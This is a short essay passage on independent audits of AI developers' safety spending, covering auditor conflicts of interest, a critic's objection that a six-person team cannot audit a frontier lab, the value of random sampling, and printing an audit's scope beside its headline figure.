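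Companies pay their financial auditors, and critics of private AI auditing point to the conflicts of interest this has caused in accounting. American law responded with safeguards that could also work for audits of safety spending. At a listed company, a committee of independent directors must hire the auditor, and the partner in charge must step aside after five years. It would be safer still for a public body to appoint the auditor and collect the fee from the developer. Officials who wanted a particular result could abuse that power, but the developer would not be choosing its own auditor.

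An audit may give false comfort by persuading people that someone has checked everything. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", the security specialist Jacob Krell argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects such a small team to spend most of its time keeping up with documents, and calls what lies beyond its reach "sampling error dressed up as assurance". His objection is strong against a team that reads whatever it has time for, but weaker against one that checks a random sample, because 100 randomly chosen projects put the same upper limit on the share that are mislabelled whether the lab has 500 projects or 50,000. Six people could check such a sample for one narrow question, but they couldn't also be sure that the list of projects was complete. Checking that list deserves most of their time.

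Even a sound audit could mislead people who see only the words "independently verified". An auditor can confirm that $120m went to safety research without judging whether any of the research was good. Printing the scope next to the figure would help, as in "3% of R&D compute, January to March, company's own definition, limited assurance, 30 projects tested".
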